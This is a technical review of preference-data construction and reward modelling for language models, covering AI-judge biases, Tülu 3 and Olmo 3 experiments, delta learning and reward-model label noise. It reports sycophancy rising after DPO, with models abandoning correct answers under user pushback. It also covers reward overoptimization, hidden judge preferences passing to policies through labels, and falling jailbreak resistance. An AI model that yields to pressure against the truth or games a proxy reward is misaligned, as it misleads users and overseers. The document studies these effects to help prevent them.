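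Position bias mostly adds random error to preference labels, provided that the order of the responses is random. A response's text doesn't show where it appeared in the judge's prompt, so a policy cannot learn to write answers that benefit from the bias. But if a pipeline always listed one model's responses first, a judge that favors the first answer would in effect favor that model's style. The bias can be large. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues) shows that changing only the order of the answers could make a weaker model, Vicuna-13B, beat ChatGPT on 66 of 80 questions with ChatGPT as the judge. *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures position bias across nine judge models, checking separately whether a judge repeats its own verdict and whether the verdict stays the same when the answers are swapped.

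The policy controls style, unlike position, and can add headings and lists to any answer whether or not they help. In experiments reported in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models and LLM judges preferred the more structured response 89.5% of the time and the more verbose one 60.1% of the time. Across all the biases studied in the paper, the models' preference conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. Common precautions against position bias don't correct for style bias. The Arena-Hard benchmark, as *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024) describes it, has the judge compare each pair in both orders, but a preference for lists would favor the same response both times.

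Judges may also favor text from their own model family. *UDA* (2025) found that this bias ranged from −38% to +90% across models on Arena-Hard questions, so some models underrate their own answers. UltraFeedback and Nectar may both have this bias, since GPT-4 judged responses written by GPT-4 and other OpenAI models. If GPT-4 overrated those responses, a policy trained on the labels would learn to write more like an OpenAI model, and would score higher on benchmarks that use GPT-4 as the judge.

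*A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats each bias in an AI judge as overconfidence on an identifiable group of comparisons, such as those involving the judge's own family, and corrects the judge's probabilities afterward, which improved predictions on preference benchmarks. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) sorts 12 types of bias into four categories and measures each type only on comparisons that the judge first got right, to separate bias from plain error. Developers have also built models specifically for judging, but Lambert notes that few documented training recipes use them, partly because the leading general models are already trained extensively as judges.

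Some apparent bias in AI labels reflects a choice between values. *Helpful or Safe?* examined 500 random pairs from the binarized version of UltraFeedback, which reduces the four aspects to one chosen and one rejected response. Two general-purpose reward models agreed with the labels on 73.0% and 74.6% of the pairs. A scorer trained on safety data agreed on 45.2%, slightly below the 50% expected by chance. *Helpful or Safe?* interprets the labels as favoring helpfulness over safety. Because the gap from chance is small, a more cautious reading is that the labels contain almost no information about safety, which fits Cui and colleagues' statement that they did not deliberately add safety conversations. A policy trained only on these pairs would be unlikely to become safer and might become less safe.

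### What changed when Tülu 3 changed the data

For Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues updated the UltraFeedback procedure. They replaced older models in the pool with newer ones, added some responses from the policy's own SFT checkpoint, and had GPT-4o rate the responses. They then varied the data and ran DPO on each version.

Scores on several benchmarks rose as the number of unique prompts grew. The final datasets contain 271,409 pairs for the 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter model. New prompts gave slightly better results than prompts reused from the SFT stage, but the best dataset combined the two.

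Training on more pairs from the same prompts did not help. UltraFeedback has four responses to each of its 64,000 prompts, enough to form about 383,000 pairs. Training on that many gave about the same average score as training on 64,000 pairs, with slight losses on AlpacaEval and on two tests of reading and arithmetic. The extra pairs probably didn't help because they contain no new judgments, as the ratings of four responses already determine the order within all six pairs. Even fresh judgments would probably have brought only a modest gain. Under the √(log M) ceiling that Aouad and colleagues fitted, six times as many comparisons raise the best attainable reward by about 8%.

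The team also took the prompts from three existing datasets (UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref) and generated new responses and labels for them. DPO on the regenerated data beat DPO on the originals. Because the experiment replaced the responses and labels together, it can't show whether GPT-4o labels better than the people who labelled the original MultiPref data. Newer models wrote the new responses, and that alone might account for the improvement.

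The same caution applies to the comparison with UltraFeedback as a whole. The team's best mix beat it by 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters and by 3.3 points at 70 billion. Lambert and colleagues suggest that the gap grew because most of UltraFeedback's responses came from models weaker than the 70-billion-parameter model they were training. The mix was also several times larger than UltraFeedback, and the team had selected it using the same development benchmarks. Fourteen of the candidate mixes averaged between 60.54 and 62.27, a range narrow enough for noise to affect the choice. The Olmo 3 team later tried updating this procedure but got no improvement, so it paired responses from a strong model with responses from a weak one instead.

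One of the smaller experiments shows that relative labels can favour a response that breaks its instructions. The team added checkable constraints, such as a required format, to about 66,000 prompts and used GPT-4o's ratings to pick a chosen response for each. A program then found that only about 26,000 of the chosen responses obeyed their constraints, so in roughly 60% of pairs, training would reinforce a response that had broken its instruction. GPT-4o may have made mistakes, or all four responses may have failed and the label went to the best of them. Filtering out the failures raised the IFEval score by only 1 point and slightly lowered the average, so the team kept the unfiltered version.

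Pairs that needed no judge worked better. GPT-4o rewrote a prompt to loosen one of its constraints, and the response to the looser prompt became the rejected response for the original, so the difference between the two responses is known by construction. About 20,000 such pairs raised IFEval scores significantly but slightly lowered the average. Similar sets aimed at mathematics and coding improved neither their target skill nor the average.

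### Five judges with nearly the same score

To choose a judge, Lambert and colleagues had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and responses, then trained a policy with DPO on each set of labels.

| Judge | Average | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 57.3 | 20.6 | 60.4 | 62.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.2 | 21.5 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 57.0 | 20.6 | 59.9 | 62.2 |
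| GPT-4o mini | 56.9 | 21.4 | 60.1 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 56.6 | 18.6 | 58.2 | 62.2 |

They concluded that the judges perform similarly and chose GPT-4o for its convenience, price and speed. This is a sound practical choice, since the top four averages differ by 0.4 points, about as much as seed noise alone could produce in the team's 8-billion-parameter SFT runs. The 0.7-point gap between first and last place is harder to dismiss. In another of the team's experiments, the best DPO run on UltraFeedback raised an early SFT checkpoint by only 1.6 points, from 55.7 to 57.3. If the judge test started from a similar model, 0.7 points is a large part of the total gain available from DPO.

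The further inference that the choice of judge hardly affects the policy is much weaker. Two companies made all five judges, which rated the same responses, and the same averaging rule turned their ratings into pairs. Any preference the judges share, such as one for structured answers, would appear in all five sets of labels, so comparing them would not reveal it.

The benchmarks would probably miss a style bias passed on by the AI judge. Eleven of the twelve scores in the average test answers, constraints or safety, so a policy could learn to favour headings and bullet points without lowering those scores much. Only AlpacaEval depends on style, and it uses an LLM judge, so a bias shared by the training and test judges would raise the score. Argilla's results also suggest that benchmarks can miss such differences, since changing half of the chosen responses left Notus and Zephyr with almost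 the same scores on chat benchmarks. A better test would measure formatting, length and resemblance to the judge's own writing in the five policies' responses, and have people compare the responses.

### Experiments that follow a bias from judge to policy

Studies from 2026 test whether models inherit label bias by planting a known bias in the labels and looking for it in the trained model. The clearest one for DPO is *BA-DPO* (2026), which uses a modified version of UltraFeedback whose responses are signed with names. Simulated annotators favored some groups of names over others. The reference model signed with each group equally often, so any preference in the final policy had to come from the labels. DPO picked up the bias in every setting and model tested. It also picked up length and formatting biases from the human raters in MultiPref, so the problem isn't specific to AI judges. A version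 of DPO that adjusts for the annotators' shared bias removed most of it without moving the policy farther from the reference model.

A judge's bias can also pass through its labels on unrelated text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026) had a neutral model write sequences of numbers. The judge was a copy of that model instructed to love a particular animal. For each prompt, the chosen sequence was the one whose probability rose most under that instruction, and the rejected sequence was the one whose probability rose least. After DPO on these pairs, the neutral model tended to favor the judge's animal in multiple-choice questions. When the labels were reversed, its preference moved the other way. The effects were small, clear for cats and lions but weak for pandas. In some cases, a second round of labeling and training strengthened them.

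*Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the idea to GRPO, using the judge's scores directly as the reward. The policy writes lists of invented words or numbers, and a judge that prefers one animal scores them. Because reinforcement learning also changes a model in many ways unrelated to the judge's preference, the experiment compares two runs whose judges prefer different animals and measures how far the policies' preferences move apart. The judge's preference carried over to the policy through the scores alone.

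The conditions in these two experiments favor transfer. In their main versions, the judge and the policy start from the same model, which earlier work had found strengthens such transfer. Magistrali and colleagues also used the judge's internal probabilities and ran only preliminary tests with written verdicts, whereas Tülu 3 and UltraFeedback used written ratings. Conditions are less favorable when GPT-4o labels data for a Llama model. An open pipeline would match the experiments more closely if Llama 3.1 405B labeled pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. The five-judge comparison suggests that the 405B model is a reasonable alternative to a closed judge and easier to inspect.

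## How different the chosen and rejected responses should be

For the Olmo 3 models that answer without writing out their reasoning, Ettinger and colleagues built almost half of the preference data without a judge. One model wrote every chosen response and a much smaller model wrote every rejected one, on the assumption that the larger model usually does better. In this method, called delta learning, the policy learns from the difference in quality between the two responses, so the chosen response does not have to be better than what the policy can already write.

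### Why a pair can teach more than its better half

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) claim in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* that preference training on pairs of responses can raise a model's quality above that of the chosen responses, even when SFT on those same chosen responses does not help the model or makes it worse.

They first tested this on the number of bold section headings in a response, which is easy to count. Llama 3.2 3B averaged 5.9 per response before training.

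| Training | Headings per response |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on responses with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings chosen over 3 | 6.1 |
| DPO, 2 headings chosen over 3 | 1.1 |

SFT trained the model toward the three headings in its data. The DPO loss depends only on how the policy ranks the two responses, so training on the pairs favored more headings than the alternative but set no limit on the number. The trained model turned nearly every word into a heading. This supports the hypothesis and shows that DPO can move a policy far beyond anything in its data.

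To explain why the same effect could improve quality, Geng and colleagues analyzed a simple classifier. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the correct one. If a student is right 80% of the time and two teachers are right 70% and 60% of the time, the cosines of their angles with the correct direction are 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31. Imitating the better teacher pulls the student toward 70%. Preference training instead moves the student along the better teacher's direction minus the worse one's, and the component of that difference in the correct direction is 0.59 − 0.31 = 0.28. This component is positive whenever one teacher is more accurate than the other, even if both are poor.

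The rest of the difference consists of the teachers' errors, which harm the student if they line up with its own errors. This seldom happens because random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student if training stops before the teachers' errors build up. The proof treats the errors as random, but language models that learned from similar web text may share mistakes, which would weaken the result.

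The full-scale test started from Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model and used Tülu 3's prompts. Qwen 2.5 3B generated the chosen responses and Qwen 2.5 1.5B the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the average over eleven benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4. Tülu 3's own preference data, which used responses from models of up to 72 billion parameters and about $10,000 of GPT-4o ratings, gave 63.0, a difference within noise. Qwen 2.5 3B averages only 57.5, so the tuned model scored almost six points higher than the model that generated its chosen responses.

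Model size was also a reasonable substitute for a judge. Choosing the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's preference on 80.5% of these pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels for the same responses gave a score of 62.9.

Ettinger and colleagues compared DPO with further SFT on a development version of their 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. Qwen3 32B generated the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The model averaged 70.3 over ten benchmarks before either treatment. Further SFT on the chosen responses lowered all ten scores and cut the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised the average to 72.9. The gains from DPO were largest in mathematics and coding, with AIME 2025 rising from 58.8 to 66.3, but IFEval fell from 79.7 to 75.2.

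This case differs from Geng's because Qwen3 32B averages 83.2 and is much stronger than the student. Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that imitating Qwen3 32B's responses no longer helped because the student had already trained on better ones. The test therefore shows that DPO can improve a model with responses that no longer help in SFT, while the evidence that weak teachers are enough comes from Geng.

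### How large the gap should be

Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and had GPT-4o rate a sample of each model's responses from 1 to 5. Benchmark gains grew with the average rating gap between chosen and rejected responses up to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Tülu 3's judged data fell on the same curve. The quality of the chosen responses mattered mainly when it was below the level of the model being trained.

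Two datasets left the student worse than before training. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the chosen responses, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones. The chosen and rejected responses were close in quality and far better than the student's own, and the student became less likely to write either during DPO. Geng and colleagues suspect that the training was suppressing good behavior.

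The Olmo 3 team ran into a similar problem with judged pairs. It modernized the UltraFeedback-style procedure behind OLMo 2's data, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-4.1 as the judge and using newer models to write the responses, but the average did not improve. Ettinger and colleagues attribute this to a pool of models that were all too good, so the chosen and rejected responses differed little. They then included responses from weak models in every set and used the lowest-rated response, instead of a random lower-rated one, as the rejected response.

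| Preference data for DPO | Average of nine | AlpacaEval | BigBenchHard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT checkpoint) | 51.9 | 23.8 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 35.2 | 55.6 | 84.5 |
| Newer judge and response models | 55.4 | 47.5 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
| The same, with weak models included | 56.3 | 44.4 | 50.4 | 81.9 |
| The same, with the worst response rejected | 57.4 | 47.0 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
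| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B only | 57.6 | 46.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| Both kinds of pair | 60.4 | 49.8 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

Compared with the OLMo 2 data, the newer judge's data raised AlpacaEval by 12.3 points and lowered the other eight benchmarks by an average of 1.7. The policy would show this pattern if it had learned the AI judge's preferences, but also if it had improved at chat.

The two changes added about one point each. Their combined gain of about two points is well above the seed noise that Lambert and colleagues measured in their 8-billion-parameter SFT runs, but each figure comes from a single recipe on a single checkpoint. Mixing both kinds of pair beats delta pairs alone by an average of 2.8 points, but BigBenchHard accounts for about 70% of that gain, and the other eight benchmarks improve by about one point on average.

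### When two generators are too few

A single pair of models also gives the student a shortcut. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider any surface feature that the larger model uses with frequency p_c and the smaller one with frequency p_r. If the two models write independently, a classifier that looks at nothing else identifies the chosen response with accuracy

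1/2 + 1/2 · |p_c − p_r|

Suppose the larger model draws a box around its final answer in 90% of math responses and the smaller one does so in 30%. A reward model could then pick the chosen response 80% of the time by looking for the box, without checking the math. Adding more pairs from the same two models does not help, because the gap stays the same. With many generators, the chosen response sometimes comes from the model that boxes its answers less often, so the gap can average out, unless stronger models generally use the box more.

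Curci and colleagues then kept the prompts from an OLMo 2 preference dataset but replaced its judged responses with pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B. The original data improved all six students. The single-pair data made half of them worse, and the rest either stayed level or gained far less. For OLMo 2 1B, the model the dataset was designed for, the average over four benchmarks rose by 4.8 points with the original data and fell by 0.1 with single-pair data, averaged over several pairs of generators. During training, the students separated chosen from rejected responses more easily in the single-pair data, yet they improved less on the benchmarks, which is consistent with overoptimization of DPO's implicit reward. Adding more generators, still without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most students.

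These results conflict with Geng's, and partly with Olmo 3's. Curci and colleagues also tested chosen responses from Qwen3 32B paired with rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, the combination that beat the OLMo 2 data by 2.1 points in the Olmo 3 tests. Student size does not explain the disagreement, since their students included models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It could come from differences in the students' earlier training, the prompts or the benchmarks.

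Another failure involves models that answer questions by searching. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026), training on pairs that preferred a 7-billion-parameter search model's responses to those of its 3-billion-parameter sibling lowered the score of a stronger student, Qwen3 8B, by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a test of multi-step questions. Model size is also a less reliable guide to which response is better on hard tasks. Checking answers could rank only about a fifth of the pairs, mostly because both responses were wrong. Among the reasoning pairs it could rank, the larger model had the right answer about 66% of the time.

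Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, examined which differences between chosen and rejected responses matter for mathematical reasoning. They sampled solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model and used them to train an 8-billion-parameter one, whose average math score was about 71.1. Pairs with a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one raised the average to 73.0, but every other combination also raised it, including pairs with an incorrect chosen answer and a correct rejected one. If correctness were the main signal, reversing it should have lowered the score. The differences are small, however, so some of the gain may come from DPO on any mathematical text. In a separate experiment, they took every rejected response from a 3-billion-parameter model and the chosen ones from increasingly strong models. Math scores barely changed, while science and coding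 scores kept rising.

### A flaw that arrives with the better teacher

If a preference pair teaches the differences between the writers of its two responses, it can also teach their bad habits. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced one such habit, sycophancy, through the Olmo 3 pipeline. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that it answered correctly, then pushed back with remarks such as "Are you sure?" or "I checked the textbook and your answer is wrong." The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model abandoned its correct answer, averaged over eleven such remarks.

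The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model had a rate of 12% after SFT, 32% after DPO and 33% after RLVR. To find the source of the increase, Blank and colleagues retrained the SFT checkpoint on parts of the preference data. Training on only the judged pairs, which were written by a pool of 23 models, led to a rate of 21%. Training on only the delta pairs led to a rate of 35% according to the study's main text and 38.1% according to its detailed results. When the labels of the delta pairs were reversed, the rate fell to 0.6%. Reversing the labels isn't a fix, because it also lowered accuracy on the full question set from 58% to 39%, although part of that drop came from long answers that the test cut off.

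They then trained 15 students on pairs from nine teacher models. The natural logarithm of the chosen teacher's sycophancy rate divided by the rejected teacher's rate predicted the student's rate, with an R² of 0.76. Five of the 15 show the pattern:

| Chosen teacher (its rate) | Rejected teacher (its rate) | Log-ratio | Student's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 3.1 | 38.1% |
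| Qwen3 4B (6.7%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 2.4 | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 0.6 | 22.2% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | −0.5 | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | −3.1 | 0.6% |

OLMo 2 32B gives in twice as often as Qwen3 32B, but the student trained with its responses as the chosen ones gave in as often after training as before, because the rejected teacher gave in even more. The 15 pairs reuse the same few teachers, so they are weaker evidence for the relationship than 15 separate observations would be.

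The effect does not depend on DPO's exact loss. Six other methods that learn from good and bad examples (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO) gave rates between 32% and 45%. The 44.5% rate for one version of APO is unreliable, since about half of that model's second answers were unreadable. SFT on the chosen responses alone gave a rate of 21%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's.

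In Tülu 3, which uses a different base model, DPO on the judged data lowered the rate from 11% after SFT to 7%. When Blank and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses with pairs from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, the rate rose to 27%.

The size of the problem depends on how users push back. When the user's remark named a specific wrong option, the Olmo model gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO and 96.7% after. Averaged over all 17 remarks, including the six of this kind, the rate rose from 42.5% to 54.6%. The study covers student models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on factual questions.

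### How ordinary text can carry the habit

The preference data contain almost no examples of the behavior. Only 4% of the conversations have more than one turn, and just 11 of about 260,000 pairs involve a user correcting a fact. The labels also did not favor agreement in general. When one response endorsed a user's false belief and the other did not, the endorsing response was chosen only 10.6% of the time.

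DPO's implicit reward offers an explanation. Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Given two responses y₁ and y₂, one from each model, the odds that C wrote y₁ are

[p_C(y₁) · p_R(y₂)] / [p_C(y₂) · p_R(y₁)]

where p_C and p_R are the probabilities that each model gives to a response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the logarithm of these odds equals the difference between the two rewards. The reward that fits the labels best is therefore

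r(y) = log( p_C(y) / p_R(y) )

This reward includes no judgment of quality. For the flour question, suppose C and R each write a bare "750 g" 30% of the time, while C writes a version that ends by checking the sum 4% of the time and R does so 1% of the time. The bare answer has a reward of log 1 = 0, and the checked answer has a reward of log 4, or about 1.4. At β = 1, the ideal DPO policy makes the checked answer four times as likely, relative to the bare one, as it was under the reference model. SFT on C's responses would mostly teach the bare answer, because C writes it far more often.

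Blank and colleagues apply the same ratio to sycophancy, replacing the probabilities with the teachers' measured sycophancy rates. This is an approximation because the students never saw the teachers respond to pushback. A student would have to learn from ordinary answers to resemble Qwen3 32B more than Qwen3 0.6B, then keep that resemblance in conversations the data do not cover. It is unknown which features of the text allow this. Unlike in the number-sequence experiments by Magistrali and colleagues, this transfer crossed model families, from Qwen to Olmo, though the teachers wrote the responses instead of only labeling them.

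The signal also seems to be spread thinly over the whole dataset, which makes it hard to filter out. One method compares a model's internal activations before and after DPO and removes the pairs that best match the change. Deleting 30,000 pairs this way had earlier cut a different unwanted behavior by 63%, but deleting 60,000 here did not reduce sycophancy. Blank and colleagues also scored the delta pairs by how strongly each should push a model toward yielding to pressure. Training on the 25,000 highest-scoring pairs raised the rate less than three points more than training on 25,000 random pairs did.

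### Overoptimization or a flaw learned faithfully

One interpretation is that DPO worked as intended. The labels only ranked Qwen3 32B's responses above Qwen3 0.6B's, and the two models do differ in how often they give in to pushback. The student's behavior followed from the teachers' measured rates in both directions, as it would if the student had learned the pairs correctly. On this interpretation, the flaw comes from the data, and a stronger pull toward the reference model would reduce it only by also reducing everything else the student learns from the pairs.

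The case for overoptimization rests on how far the student exceeded its teachers. Its sycophancy rate of 38.1% is almost three times that of the more sycophantic teacher, just as the model trained to prefer three headings over two went on to write 81. Resembling one model more than another is a proxy for quality, and here the student improved on the proxy but behaved worse under pressure. Curci's students also show that a model can fit the pairs without getting better. But the full Olmo 3 preference data raised average benchmark scores, so the loss was confined to a behavior that those benchmarks do not measure.

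Sycophancy rose from 14% with 10,000 delta pairs to 33% with 100,000, and the share of pairs that the student ranked correctly rose with it. The student may have learned sycophancy from the data, since more preference data made the reward model harder to exploit in the experiments by Gao and colleagues. However, each run made one pass over its pairs, so the larger datasets also brought more optimization. A better test would track sycophancy and benchmark scores throughout a run at each of several values of β. If most of the benchmark gains come before the rise in sycophancy, stopping early would help. If the two rise together, the remedy is to choose different teachers.

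The evidence suggests that the faithful reading explains the direction of the change, since swapping the teachers reverses it, and that overoptimization explains its size. Changing the teachers is the remedy with the most support so far. Blank and colleagues recommend drawing chosen and rejected responses from models with similar sycophancy rates, which tends to happen when a judge picks them from a large pool.

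Screening teachers for one flaw may not catch others. After DPO with Qwen 2.5 3B's responses chosen over 1.5B's, the Tülu student's average score for resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) fell from 90.1 to 74.7. Geng and colleagues suspect this is because the 3B teacher resists jailbreaks less well than the 1.5B one (57.6 against 71.1). That doesn't explain why the student's score also fell, to 82.0, with their Llama pair, in which the chosen teacher was the more resistant. Tülu 3's judged data lowered the score too, to 79.1, so part of the drop probably comes from the prompts that all these datasets share.

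## Training the reward model

DPO trains on the preference pairs themselves, but for open-ended prompts PPO and GRPO first need a reward model trained on them.

### From language model to score

Huang and colleagues start from the finished SFT model, as is usual, and add an output layer with random initial weights. These weights have a standard deviation of 1/√(d + 1), where d is the number of values in the model's internal representation of the text. Because the score is a weighted sum of those d values, this choice keeps the first scores on a similar scale in small and large models.

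Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, started from the pretrained LLaMA 7B, without SFT. They trained on 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human judgments about helpfulness and harmlessness, and added an imitation term to the usual loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) − β_rm · log p(y_w|x)

The second term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response. The same network computes p, using a next-token output layer in place of the scoring layer. The SFT loss may partly make up for the missing SFT stage, but its separate effect is unknown because Zheng and colleagues set its weight, β_rm, to 1 in every experiment.

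A reward model outputs a number at every token, but N+ uses only the one at the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the response. Training never corrects the other outputs, so they aren't valid scores. Huang and colleagues found that these other outputs were almost always negative for every policy and reward model they examined. In one example, the outputs were between about −4 and −7 for much of a summary, and the output at the end-of-sequence token was 0.65. Code that read the score a few tokens too early would therefore return a very different number without raising an error.

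A response cut off by the length limit has no end marker and so no valid score. Huang and colleagues give it a fixed reward of −1 during PPO. How harsh that penalty is depends on where the scores' zero point lies, which the pairwise loss does not determine. They shift the scores so that human-written reference summaries average 0, which puts an unfinished summary one point below the average reference.

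### How often the scores match human choices

Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on about 93,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries. The table gives averages over seeds, and its third column gives results on news articles, a kind of text that was not in the training data.

| Pythia size | Matches people, Reddit (%) | Matches people, news (%) | Matches GPT-3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 62.8 | 62.7 | Just under 40 |
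| 2.8B | 66.9 | 66.5 | 72.6 |
| 6.9B | 68.9 | 68.6 | 76.7 |

The 1B and 2.8B models differ by only four points in agreement with people but by about 35 points in agreement with GPT-3.5. Reward models with similar accuracy can therefore have learned quite different things. The agreement rates are averages, and they vary widely between batches of labels. The 1B model matched people on 50.8% of pairs in one batch, no better than chance, and on 77.1% in another.

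DPO's implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model at all three sizes and with every seed, even though both were trained on the same pairs in the same order. Huang and colleagues suspect that DPO has the harder task. An explicit model can widen the gap between two scores by changing its final layer, while DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

Zheng and colleagues looked at the test pairs where their reward models' scores differed most from human choices. On Chinese data, the model often gave the higher score to a longer response that contained invented facts. On English data, it gave lower scores to responses that admitted to lacking information. For example, one prompt asked for a recipe for kleicha, an Iraqi pastry. People preferred a response that requested more details, but the reward model gave a higher score to one that wrongly described the dish as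 porridge.

### Finding the wrong labels

Some disagreements come from the labels. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, cite an average agreement of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers. To find the doubtful labels in HH-RLHF, they trained ten reward models based on Llama 2 7B on the same pairs in different random orders. The strength of a preference is the average over the ten models of

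r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)

A strongly negative value means that the models score the rejected response higher even after training on the opposite label. For a prompt about how to study efficiently for a test, the chosen response was "That's a tough one," the rejected one gave a paragraph of advice, and the strength was −5.86. The strength was 0.003 for a pair of nearly identical follow-up questions about a running routine, and 9.16 for a pair in which the chosen response refused to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one supplied an address.

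About 25% of the training pairs had negative strength. Wang and colleagues sorted the pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the weakest 20% of pairs did worse than chance on the validation set, so Wang and colleagues call these pairs incorrect. Models trained on the next 20%, the ambiguous pairs, were about 50% accurate. Models trained on the remaining 60% learned useful preferences, though training on the strongest tenth alone did not produce the best model.

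GPT-4 relabeled the validation pairs as an outside check. It agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. This supports the method but does not show which labels are wrong. The ten models differ only in the order of their data, so they would share any bias found in most of the labels. If labelers usually favored longer answers, the models' vote would mark a correct preference for a short answer as an error. GPT-4 could make the same mistake, since LLM judges also tend to favor longer responses.

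### Flipping, smoothing and margins

Wang and colleagues tested three remedies, the first of which was to flip the labels of suspect pairs. A reward model trained on the flipped pairs did much better on the validation set, as expected if those pairs' original labels were mostly wrong.

The second, label smoothing, treats each label as probably right instead of certain:

loss = −(1 − α) · log p − α · log(1 − p)

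Here p is the model's probability that the chosen response wins. The ordinary loss always falls as the gap between the two scores widens. With smoothing, the loss is lowest at a gap of log((1 − α)/α), which is 2.2 at α = 0.1, and rises beyond it. Smoothing helped with the suspect pairs and the strongest ones, where ordinary training quickly drove the loss to zero and the model learned surface patterns. It did almost nothing for the ambiguous pairs.

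The third remedy adds a margin to the loss, so that pairs with a stronger preference need a wider score gap. Wang and colleagues print the formula with the margin outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training. Llama 2's version, which they cite as precedent, subtracts the margin from the score gap inside the sigmoid. In that version, with a gap of 2, a margin of 2 raises the loss from 0.13 to 0.69, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The margin slightly improved accuracy on almost all kinds of pairs.

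They then compared a baseline with four variants: flipping, margin, flipping with margin, and smoothing with margin. The baseline and the margin-only model scored highest on the original validation set, which has the same labeling errors as the training set. The accuracy of these two models fluctuated widely on pairs relabeled by GPT-4 and on pairs where GPT-4 agreed with the original label. The three models that corrected or softened suspect labels were steadier and better overall, so choosing by the original validation set would have selected one of the two worse models.

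The reward models divided the same way in PPO. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty to avoid masking differences between them. With the baseline and margin-only models, KL divergence from the reference model rose sharply and erratically late in training, and perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable the generated text is, fluctuated. With the other three, KL divergence rose steadily and perplexity stayed fairly stable. A smooth rise in KL divergence doesn't establish that a policy is good, but GPT-4 also judged the final policies. All four combinations clearly beat the baseline on harmful prompts and improved less on ordinary requests for help. Since the margin-only model was among them, a policy can improve on harmful prompts even when its training run looks unstable, at least on a test of 100 prompts.

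### When the policy moves away from the training pairs

As PPO changes the policy, its responses look less like those in the preference pairs. Wang and colleagues found that the reward model then gave responses to the same prompt increasingly similar scores. One of the two ways they tried to restore the differences was to add a contrastive loss, which trains the network to represent different responses differently. This loss made PPO's rewards more stable and the final policy slightly better.

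The other, MetaRM, uses unlabeled responses from the current policy. Each training step first makes a trial change to the reward model that spreads out its scores for those responses. It then computes the ordinary preference loss with the changed model and uses the result to update the original model. This gives more weight to preference pairs when training on them also spreads out the scores of the policy's current responses. The method doesn't check which of those responses is better, so wider gaps could also mean more confident mistakes.

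Repeating MetaRM and PPO over several rounds helped at first. GPT-4 preferred the policy to the SFT model on 39% of helpfulness prompts after one round, 73% after three and 67% after four, and most of the rest were ties. Win rates also dropped in the last round on harmlessness and summarization, and human judges found the same drops. The helpfulness and harmlessness tests used only 100 prompts each, so any single drop could be due to chance, but drops on all three tasks with both kinds of judge probably are not. In the fourth round on HH-RLHF, reward kept growing while perplexity began to rise, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the reward was no longer reliable.

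### Why a better test score need not give a better policy

Zheng and colleagues found early on that accuracy on held-out pairs, the usual criterion for choosing a reward model, can be misleading. Their reward model was about as accurate after 200 steps, or about a fifth of an epoch, as after a full epoch, but PPO with the 200-step model gave poor results. They also used the reward model to initialize PPO's value model, so the poor results could have come from either the rewards or the initialization.

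Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made a more direct comparison in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They trained four reward models of two sizes, on either UltraFeedback alone or a mix of six datasets, and used each to train the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 policy with PPO. RewardBench measures how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The best-of-16 column shows the gain from sampling 16 responses from the SFT model and keeping the one the reward model scores highest.

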